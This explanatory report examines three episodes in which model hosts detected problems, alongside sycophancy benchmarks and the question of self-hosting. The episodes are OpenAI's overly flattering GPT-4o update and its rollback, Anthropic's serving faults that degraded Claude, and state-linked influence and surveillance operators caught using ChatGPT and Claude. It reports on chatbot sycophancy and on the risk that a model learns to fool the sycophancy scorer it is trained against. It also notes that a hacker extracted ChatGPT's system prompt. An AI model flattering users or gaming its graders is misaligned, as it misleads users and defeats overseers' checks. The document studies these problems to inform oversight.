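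| Tuesday, April 29 | Altman says the rollback is complete for free users; OpenAI publishes its first statement that night |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation |

OpenAI's account does not specify what first alerted the company to the problem after the launch. OpenAI says it watched "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback" for two days, and that by Sunday the model was clearly not meeting its expectations. User feedback could mean ratings, complaints to the company or posts on Reddit. OpenAI does not cite any figure that changed or say when anyone noticed a change. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seem unlikely to have been the first warning, because they had been favourable to the update before launch.

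Public complaints began right away, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. By the time The Decoder reported on the rollout, Altman had conceded that GPT-4o "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, and promised a fix. VentureBeat named Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in 2023, among the early critics. On Sunday, Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. Public posts therefore came before the repair and probably before any internal measurement had confirmed the problem, but OpenAI would have to publish its monitoring records to establish the order.

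The first known warnings came before either. Testers had doubts, and in March Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no one else ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI hosted the conversations and could have searched them for similar cases, but its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child sexual abuse material, and the company was not yet searching for signs of psychological distress.

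On Sunday night OpenAI made the fastest fix it could, changing the hidden instructions in ChatGPT's system prompt. A hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the change, and Fortune reported his comparison. Willison believed that OpenAI had removed the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI later confirmed that it had changed the prompt but did not say what it had removed.

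OpenAI took about a day to restore the old model because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. According to The Decoder (2025), the rollback finished overnight for free users and was due to reach paying users later on Tuesday.

OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced responses". It was more balanced than HH, but it was GG, the update from late March, and Altman's complaint about the last couple of updates covered GG too. The rollback removed the latest increase in flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a model that OpenAI's chief executive considered sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

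### How much the ratings explain

Sharma and colleagues had already found that people, and models trained to predict people's preferences, often favour a well-written sycophantic answer over an accurate one. A chatbot trained on those preferences would probably learn to flatter.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published copies from each stage of training. Three benchmarks measured whether each copy abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, agreed with the user's stated opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice. This gave nine comparisons across the three models.

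After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in some others. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training, then to 93.5% in the final model, after a further stage that rewarded answers a program could verify.

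These results don't refute OpenAI's diagnosis. Yang and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and fixed, published sets of preferences. OpenAI had a stream of ratings from a product with 500 million weekly users and could give that signal any weight it chose. OpenAI was also explaining why one version flattered users more than the previous one, and a model that is already sycophantic can become more so.

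The study does make the ratings a less complete explanation of the extra flattery. Some of it could have come from supervised fine-tuning, which is part of the new post-training in each GPT-4o update, or from the fresher data in this one. Retraining the update without the ratings signal would show how much the signal contributed, but OpenAI did not report such an experiment in its explanation.

### What OpenAI changed

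OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to consider blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase before some launches, and publish fuller release notes. In its first statement, it had also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

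OpenAI kept its promise about tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, reports a sycophancy evaluation and describes how the company trained the model to be less sycophantic. OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052, and its slower "thinking" model 0.040.

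OpenAI then measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from early A/B tests of GPT-5. The share of sycophantic answers was 69% lower than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary and did not publish the starting rate for either group. A relative drop of 69% could mean a fall from 10% to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

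Training a model on the same kind of score that later measures it is also risky, because the model may learn to score well while still flattering users in ways the scorer doesn't detect. Testing on live traffic protects against a model that has learned one set of prompts, but if the live test used the same scorer, it would miss the same flattery.

A host can also measure how often problems appear in its users' conversations. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In October, OpenAI released a further update for people in distress, which it said reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI was also using de-identified user traffic to estimate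 rates of disallowed content before release. A similar test might have caught HH if OpenAI had chosen to score responses for flattery.

It is more doubtful that OpenAI kept its promise about long-term satisfaction. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots by Kirgis and colleagues, reports that many users found GPT-5 cold and said it had forgotten the rapport they'd had with GPT-4o. Altman soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because the safer model wasn't connecting with users, with goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. People who return every day may be satisfied in the long run, but HH had also done well on daily return.

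Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users choose a friendlier tone or adjust the chatbot's enthusiasm. These options fulfilled another of OpenAI's promises, to offer more than one default personality. They do not solve the harder problem of giving people the warmth they ask for without the bad advice.

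Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to let testers' doubts block a launch, because an update that the company holds back over its tone may never become public.

### Measuring sycophancy without users' data

Outsiders have measured the same behaviour without access to users' conversations. Kirgis and colleagues had a language model play the user in 14 risky or exploratory scenarios of 20 turns each, and graded sycophancy by intensity. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that the audit's mean intensity fell from 1.98 with GPT-4o to 0.77 with GPT-5 through the API, and from 1.66 to 0.78 in ChatGPT. OpenAI's figures from live traffic also showed a decrease. The audit couldn't show how many real conversations the improvement affected.

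Models answer differently depending on whether they are accessed through a consumer app or an API. Klem and Peters gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek posts from a Reddit forum on personal conflicts, using both the consumer apps and the APIs, and collected 57,000 responses. In some tests, forum members had already judged the poster to be in the wrong. In others, the researchers presented each side of a dispute separately to see whether a model would tell both sides they were right.

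The apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs. The largest difference was a 7.56-fold increase in the odds of a sycophantic answer, which would turn a rate of 50% through the API into about 88% in the app. DeepSeek showed the reverse on the two-sided disputes, where it absolved both parties in 43% of cases in its app and 82.3% through its API. Someone who tests only an API may therefore misjudge what the public sees. That would have been a serious gap in testing in April 2025, because ChatGPT ran its own customised version of GPT-4o.

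*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested both hosted and open-weight models. A language model played a user who pushed for agreement over five messages and adapted to each reply. A judge model then read the conversation and marked it as a failure if it contained even mild unwarranted agreement or praise. Across 390 scenarios, the failure rates for eight models ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table gives results for the four models that the researchers also tested with instructions to be accurate and proportionately warm.

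| Model | Type | Ordinary instructions | Accuracy and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Hosted | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | Open-weight | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hosted | 27.4% | 8.2% |

The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, so the percentages don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use. They also built two versions of each scenario and tended to keep the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had failed, which probably makes that model look worse than it should. The benchmark is more useful for comparing versions of one model or checking whether a fix works.

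Pulipaka and colleagues' tests also bear on OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the system prompt. OpenAI considers system prompts easy to modify but less effective than further training, and Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, called them too blunt for something as subtle as polite disagreement. In the tests, new instructions made a large difference. A prompt that put accuracy first cut Gemini's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but the share of conversations in which Gemini ignored or mishandled the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The prompt in the table avoided this problem, but the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules, so it might do less well elsewhere.

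In the same tests, 94% of the sycophancy failures came after the model's first reply. A launch test that scores only the first reply would miss most of them.

### If customers had run the update themselves

If customers had run GPT-4o on their own hardware, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have stayed there, and OpenAI could not have built this reward signal from them. The update might then have been less flattering, but it would almost certainly still have been somewhat sycophantic, since Yang and colleagues found sycophancy in models trained without such ratings. A developer can also collect ratings from a hosted app, train a model on them, and release the weights for download. DeepSeek could do this because it offers both an app and open weights.

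Users would still have noticed the flattery if customers had hosted the model themselves, since anyone can type a terrible business plan into a private copy. Complaints might have built more slowly, because self-hosting customers would have installed the update over months, while ChatGPT's users all received it within two days and recognised each other's screenshots. But an operator who had kept the previous files could have put the same question to both versions, whereas ChatGPT's users couldn't go back to the old model to compare.

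If the model had been downloadable, outsiders could have run that comparison systematically. During the episode, developer Tim Duffy published a sycophancy test called syco-bench, which VentureBeat recommended to companies worried about their own models. Such a test could have shown within days that the new version flattered more than the old one and whether changing the instructions helped.

Finding the cause would have been harder. Yang and colleagues could trace sycophancy to stages of training because they had intermediate copies of the model and most of the training data. They stress that the final weights alone would not have been enough, and most open-weight releases contain only those. Outsiders would have known that the update was worse and might have suspected the ratings, but they could not have seen how heavily OpenAI weighted each reward signal. Once someone sent it convincing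 examples, OpenAI could have found the cause in its own records without reading any customer's conversations.

If operators had hosted GPT-4o themselves, the repair would have differed most. Paul Roetzer, who runs a company that teaches marketers about AI, said in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Personality Problem* that nobody can roll back an open-source model. OpenAI could not have restored the old version for everyone in a day, but an individual operator with the old files could have switched back in less time than OpenAI took, or rewritten the system prompt in a few minutes. VentureBeat saw self-hosting as protection because no vendor could change a company's chatbot overnight. However, this protects only operators who test an update before installing it. Those who installed the flattering version without testing it would have kept it until someone persuaded them to replace it.

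A company running a closed copy on an air-gapped network might not have wanted to replace it. Its managers might well have judged the update by asking employees whether they liked the new assistant, which is much the same question OpenAI asked its users in the A/B test that HH won.

When OpenAI moved to shut down GPT-4o in early 2026, a small group of devoted users begged Altman to keep it running, Fortune reported. The decision was OpenAI's because it hosted the model. If those users had held the weights, they could have chosen to keep using GPT-4o for as long as they had a machine to run it.

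## Claude's degraded answers, August and September 2025

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in the servers and software that ran Claude, not in the model or its training, and explained them on September 17 in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Microsoft and OpenAI had been able to rein in a misbehaving chatbot within days because they hosted their own models, but Anthropic's faults were in the hosting itself, and the company took a month to start fixing the first one.

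### Three faults in the serving software

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and offers it through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, so a change that works on one can degrade Claude's output on another.

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. From August 5, some ordinary short requests went to those servers and got worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why that configuration handled short requests badly. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to them. The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had reached the wrong server,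 the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Coding assistants send many requests, so a low error rate can affect many users. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

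The second fault corrupted the text of replies. A language model generates text by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, and an optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply. Others got code with obvious syntax errors.

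The third fault also affected how Claude chose tokens. To avoid nonsense, Claude draws only from the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 99%. Finding them requires sorting probabilities that many chips calculated separately, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), it could drop the most likely token. If that token had a 97% chance, Claude then had to choose from the tokens that shared the other 3%.

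An earlier workaround had been hiding this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when randomness was set to zero. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. As a simplified example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.501, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.500. If one step finds a maximum of 0.501 and the next keeps only tokens that reach it, the rounded top token is dropped. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when it believed it had fixed the mismatch. Removing it exposed the faulty approximation. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

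| | Wrong servers | Corrupted text | Lost tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | August 5 | August 25 | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Share of requests on Anthropic's API | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | Not published | Not published |
| Bedrock and Vertex AI | At most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI | Unaffected | Unaffected |
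| Repair | New routing logic from September 4 | Ended August 28 for the Opus models; rolled back September 2 | Rolled back September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

Anthropic could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

### Why the faults lasted for weeks

Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and it released new software to a small "canary" group first. The tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still finish the task. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

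A rough calculation shows how noise could hide the routing fault. Suppose Claude normally passes 80% of a 1,000-question test but only 60% of the questions that reach the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone shifts the result of a test that size by about 1.3 points. If 16% do, the expected score falls by 3.2 points, which someone might notice if the test goes through the same routing as users' requests while the fault is at its worst. Anthropic promised afterwards to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which suggests that it hadn't been doing so.

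The complaints were also hard to interpret. The first ones, in early August, looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic began investigating late in the month only because they became more frequent. The company had some reason for doubt, since complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, according to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

By then the faults overlapped. A programmer using Sonnet 4 might get poor answers for a whole session because of the sticky routing, while a colleague on a different server noticed nothing. An Opus user might see stray characters that stopped a few days later, and most Bedrock customers had no trouble. Any single explanation would have conflicted with some of the reports. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had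 seemed routine. The third fault was harder to investigate, since the same prompt could fail once and then work, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

Engineers also couldn't freely read the conversations in which Claude had gone wrong. Anthropic's internal controls limit who at the company can see users' conversations, and how and when, especially if users haven't reported them as feedback. These controls are separate from retention terms, which determine whether a conversation still exists. A user who pressed the thumbs-down button or typed "/bug" in Claude Code gave the engineers an example to work from. But someone whose code was slightly worse than usual might well have blamed the task or the prompt and reported nothing.

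Privacy is only part of the explanation, though. Anthropic later published the share of requests misrouted in a single hour and on each cloud platform, so it evidently had records of which kind of server handled each request and could count the misrouted ones without anyone reading a conversation. A program could likewise have searched for Thai characters in replies to English questions without showing the text to an engineer. As the host, Anthropic could have run such checks in August, but nobody had thought to set them up. It has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

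Engineers did not always find the full extent of a fault they knew about. According to an early notice quoted by Willison, an update to the software running the models degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until August 28, and Anthropic reversed the update for that model. The dates match those of the corrupted text. If this was the same fault, Sonnet 4 users kept receiving corrupted answers for about five days after the problem ended for Opus. Later, user reports led Anthropic to discover that the lost-token bug also affected Opus 3.

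The repair took longer than OpenAI's one-day rollback of GPT-4o. Anthropic declared the routing problem resolved on September 9 in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). According to the postmortem, the new routing did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until September 16, or Bedrock until September 18.

### Later investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had similar difficulty that autumn with Codex, its coding assistant. Public complaints grew after a new model came out in mid-September, but neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics showed a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Tests on each type of hardware, with some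 support from user retention data, showed that some older machines performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them. The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It found no single large cause for the complaints.

Detection had improved only a little by spring 2026, judging by Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April. On March 4, Anthropic reduced Claude Code's default amount of reasoning, then reversed the change on April 7 after users objected. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic didn't catch the bug in reviews, automated tests or staff use, and fixed it on April 10. On April 16, after weeks of testing, it added an instruction to keep replies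 short, then withdrew it four days later when broader tests showed a 3% drop. Users again described very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and Anthropic again credited them with making the fixes possible. It said it had immediately been able to rule out the API and the software that runs the models, where the 2025 faults had been. OpenAI may have reacted faster in May. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that OpenAI's Codex lead acknowledged two bugs that had degraded GPT-5.5 over the previous 48 hours and declared them fixed the next day, but it doesn't identify who found them.

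### If customers had run Claude themselves

A customer running its own copy of Sonnet 4 would have avoided the routing fault, because it would have had no access to Anthropic's long-context servers. The cloud platforms offer a partial test of this, since they served the same models through different arrangements. Two of the three faults never appeared there. The routing fault did, but its peak on Bedrock was about a ninetieth of its peak on Anthropic's API.

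If the model had been installed at customers' sites, the token-selection bug could have reached them too. The developer of a closed model would normally supply the software to run it, so a customer with the same chips might have received the faulty version in an update and kept it until installing another update.

Customers can also introduce faults of their own. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer's test of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The test counted valid tool calls, the structured messages a model sends to use other software, such as a search tool. The developer's copy produced 218 valid calls, while Moonshot's own service had produced 1,286 from 4,000 requests.

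Much of the gap came from a missing marker. The model's files included a prompt template with an option to end each prompt with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that the template explicitly declared, and the template didn't declare this one. Without the marker, the model continued the user's text instead of answering it. There were also smaller problems, such as vLLM not converting the labels of earlier tool calls into a standard form before passing them to the model, which Moonshot's service did.

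Moonshot corrected the template, and the number of valid calls rose to roughly 1,000. More than 300 calls still failed, some because the model tried to use tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with software that vLLM lacked. Someone who downloads a model's weights may therefore get less than the hosted service that produced its advertised scores. The developer running his own copy noticed the fault, traced it and got most of it repaired without Moonshot seeing any customer's traffic. But he had official scores to compare against and help from Moonshot's engineers, and operators who had already downloaded the old template still needed to fetch the new one.

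Scores for the same open-weight model also vary among the companies that host it for customers. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scores on HumanEval+, a coding test, ranged from 80.5% to 86.2%, a difference of only about nine of its 164 problems, so some of it may be chance. The difference by numerical precision looks more systematic. The six versions that used 8-bit numbers to save memory and run faster scored on average 5.5 points lower on a mathematics test than the thirteen that used 16-bit numbers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government service for comparing models, warns that some hosts may use lower precision without telling customers.

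A customer running its own copy of the model at least knows what it installed and when, and it has its own logs. One customer can gather a good deal of evidence about a decline. *Mystery solved* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files during the 2026 complaints. A smaller customer would have much less evidence. If it made 500 requests a day and 0.8% of them went wrong, its staff would see about four bad answers a day, perhaps each in a different department. No other company's complaints would resemble theirs, because the fault would exist only on their machines.

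Moonshot responded with a public test. It says in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that differences between its own service and other hosts are widespread, and that users need a way to tell a weak model from a badly installed one. The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. An air-gapped customer could bring in such a test with the weights and compare the results with the published scores without sending anything out. The test would quickly expose a failure as severe as the missing marker. It could still miss a fault that spoils one answer in a hundred, as Anthropic's benchmarks missed the routing error.

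## State-linked accounts found on OpenAI's and Anthropic's services

Users exposed the faults in Bing Chat, GPT-4o and Claude by complaining about the answers. A propagandist who gets a fluent translation, or a surveillance contractor who gets working code, has no reason to complain, so a developer has to search its telemetry for such customers or hear about them from someone else.

OpenAI published its first threat-intelligence report on state-linked users in February 2024. According to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, though that total also includes scammers and other criminals.

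### Five groups in February 2024

On February 14, 2024, OpenAI announced that it had worked with Microsoft to close the accounts of five government-linked hacking groups. Two of the groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools, debugged code and wrote text that could be used in phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or installing malware. Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers, looked up intelligence agencies and asked about common ways to hide processes on a computer.

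Iran's Crimson Sandstorm wanted help with app and web scripts, phishing text and ways for malware to escape detection. North Korea's Emerald Sleet looked for experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region, read up on publicly known software vulnerabilities and drafted possible phishing content. Russia's Forest Blizzard mostly researched satellite communication protocols and radar imaging.

OpenAI concluded that its models gave these groups "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what they could get from publicly available non-AI tools. Outside security experts had reached the same view when they helped OpenAI red-team GPT-4. This judgement applies to GPT-4, but Anthropic's reports on 2026 models describe much more substantial help.

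Few of these requests look like espionage on their own, since students also translate technical papers and programmers also debug scripts. The accounts mattered because of who held them. Microsoft had a head start in identifying the holders because its analysts had been tracking the groups' hacking for some time. The groups' names come from Microsoft, which uses Typhoon for Chinese groups and Blizzard for Russian ones.

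OpenAI credits "collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft" but doesn't say what Microsoft supplied. Microsoft may have shared internet or email addresses from earlier attacks, which OpenAI could look up in its own records. In that case the first clue came from outside, and OpenAI then used its logs to see what the groups had been doing. Without such a partner, a developer with the same logs might have seen only a few unremarkable customers. OpenAI also doesn't say how long the accounts had been active, so the case can't be used to measure how quickly a host finds state hackers.

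### How an account investigation works

An investigation starts with a lead, which may come from a classifier or a tip. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), planning an influence campaign, choosing its targets and writing its material produce signals that the company has trained its systems to detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, possibly tied to a scam in Cambodia, that the company closed after a tip from Meta.

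Analysts then examine the account's activity over time. OpenAI says in its October 2025 report that it concentrates on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. One request to rewrite a news story proves little, but hundreds of them, each with a different political slant and invented reporter, are hard to explain innocently. Most of that history would be missing under a zero-retention contract.

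The next task is to find other accounts run by the same people. Anthropic noticed that two Chinese surveillance operations had used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's real internet address, but this link is weak because a commercial VPN has many customers. Working hours are suggestive at best, since Beijing shares its time zone with Singapore and Taipei. An unusual habit is better evidence because few unrelated customers would share it. For example, one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, using a program called "fake_news_3.py" that requested 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image prompts each time.

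Investigators also search the internet for the text the model wrote. In a case that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls "Fish Food", a user connected to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account, with views ranging from 57 to more than 150,000. An outsider could have found all six tweets without realising that one person had requested them in the same prompt.

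Finally, the company bans the accounts and shares indicators, which are details that help others recognise the same actor, such as domain names, internet addresses and social media handles. Sharing them can protect people who have never used the company's products. OpenAI found accounts with possible North Korean links debugging code that contained previously unknown web addresses for malicious files. It submitted the addresses to a public scanning service, and several antivirus vendors now detect the files.

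### "Peer Review"

In February 2025 OpenAI reported a cluster of accounts, probably from China, that it named "Peer Review" because its operators were promoting and reviewing surveillance tools. The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, during mainland business hours, and at a pace that suggested manual typing rather than automation. More than one person may have used the same account.

Much of the work was routine office work. The operators looked up American think tanks and foreign politicians, and had ChatGPT translate and analyse screenshots of English documents, including announcements of protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities. They also generated comments about Chinese dissident groups, some in the voice of an English speaker called "Thompson", but OpenAI couldn't find any of the comments online.

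The operators also wanted sales material for a product they called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". They said it collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. They used ChatGPT to proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify any of this, and the operators had reason to exaggerate because they were trying to sell the product.

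Another account in the cluster asked ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to run the tool. The code referred most often to the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, run through Ollama, a program that lets people run open-weight models on their own machines. The same account worked on malware-analysis code that referred to models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

OpenAI had found evidence of a surveillance tool that used a model OpenAI neither made nor hosted. It learned about the tool only because the tool's builders asked ChatGPT to help debug their code. OpenAI could read the code but couldn't tell whether, where or how anyone had deployed the tool.

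OpenAI suggested that "operators of any open-source models" could help assess the impact. A cloud company could do this if it was hosting Llama for the tool's builders. If the builders ran Llama themselves, they were the operators and were unlikely to help. Banning their accounts ended the help they got from OpenAI's models with proofreading and programming, but it didn't stop any working copy of the tool.

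### Reports to the boss

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a single ChatGPT account had revealed a much larger system. The user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The plan included hostile comments about her and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

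The status report mentioned a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found it on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and Blogspot. The accounts using it posted matching memes and had creation dates clustered around late October. Almost nobody had seen the posts. By late November, no version of the campaign's YouTube video had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108.

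The user's other reports described what they called "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign critics. One said there were 300 operators in the user's province alone. A monthly report claimed that teams there had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, an image-recognition model, all on local machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this either, but the campaign material it found online did not seem to have come from its own models. Here too the user mainly used the hosted model for clerical work, and OpenAI learned about the self-hosted models from the documents involved.

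Other Chinese operators did use American AI to make the posts themselves. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters that generated comments and cartoons about data centres, electricity prices and American tariffs. The operators also had ChatGPT edit work reports, including one on how to build credible Facebook personas and keep backup accounts. OpenAI called their use of an American model ironic and said it couldn't tell why they had used one. Contractors don't necessarily follow a strategy that favours local models.

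KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) covers a case that OpenAI published on October 8. Russian operators working against Ukraine in Latin America used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, which exposed those reports to OpenAI. In one report, they said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

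An outsider following that story would have found a school event, two news reports and a politician's reaction. The operators also ran a fake research centre. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A search for AI-written text would have missed that material. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the operators had wanted a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

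The reports are imperfect evidence, though, because the same operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Peruvian news story confirms that an event took place, but not who arranged it.

### How Anthropic found nine influence operations

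Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes nine influence operations and explains, at least briefly, how the company found the accounts behind each one. It also rates most of the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to 6.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Breakout Scale |
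|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner | 4 |
| About 70 fake news sites run by LKM, a French advertising agency | Ongoing investigations of influence operations in the region | 2 |
| Turkish company's election platform aimed at Malaysia | Internal detections | 2 |
| Staff and contractors writing for Russian state media | Internal detections | Not given |
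| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Internal investigations | 3 |
| Fake news supporting Bangladesh's Awami League | Internal investigations | 3 |
| Iranian exile opposition impersonating a real activist | Internal investigations | 2 |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI, then an internal investigation | 1 |
| Campaign for the United Arab Emirates against the Muslim Brotherhood | Internal investigations | 3 |

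Two of the nine began with outsiders. Two more came from "internal detections", which probably means automated flags. The remaining five came from internal investigations and are harder to classify, because Anthropic doesn't say what prompted them. A classifier alone could have found some of these, or analysts could have found them by following earlier tips.

In the Central African case, All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company, had already reported that Wagner created and funded the radio station in 2017. Anthropic could add details of how the operation worked internally. A Russian speaker in Bangui used Claude to write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", then to score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. The same person also forged government documents. When Claude refused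 to name real people as militants, the user switched to anonymous sources.

In a case involving Kenya, OpenAI noticed an operator returning to its service and alerted Anthropic, which found someone using Claude to request political tweets in batches of exactly 50. Two hosts that share information can track people who move between their services, but neither could track someone who switched to a downloaded model.

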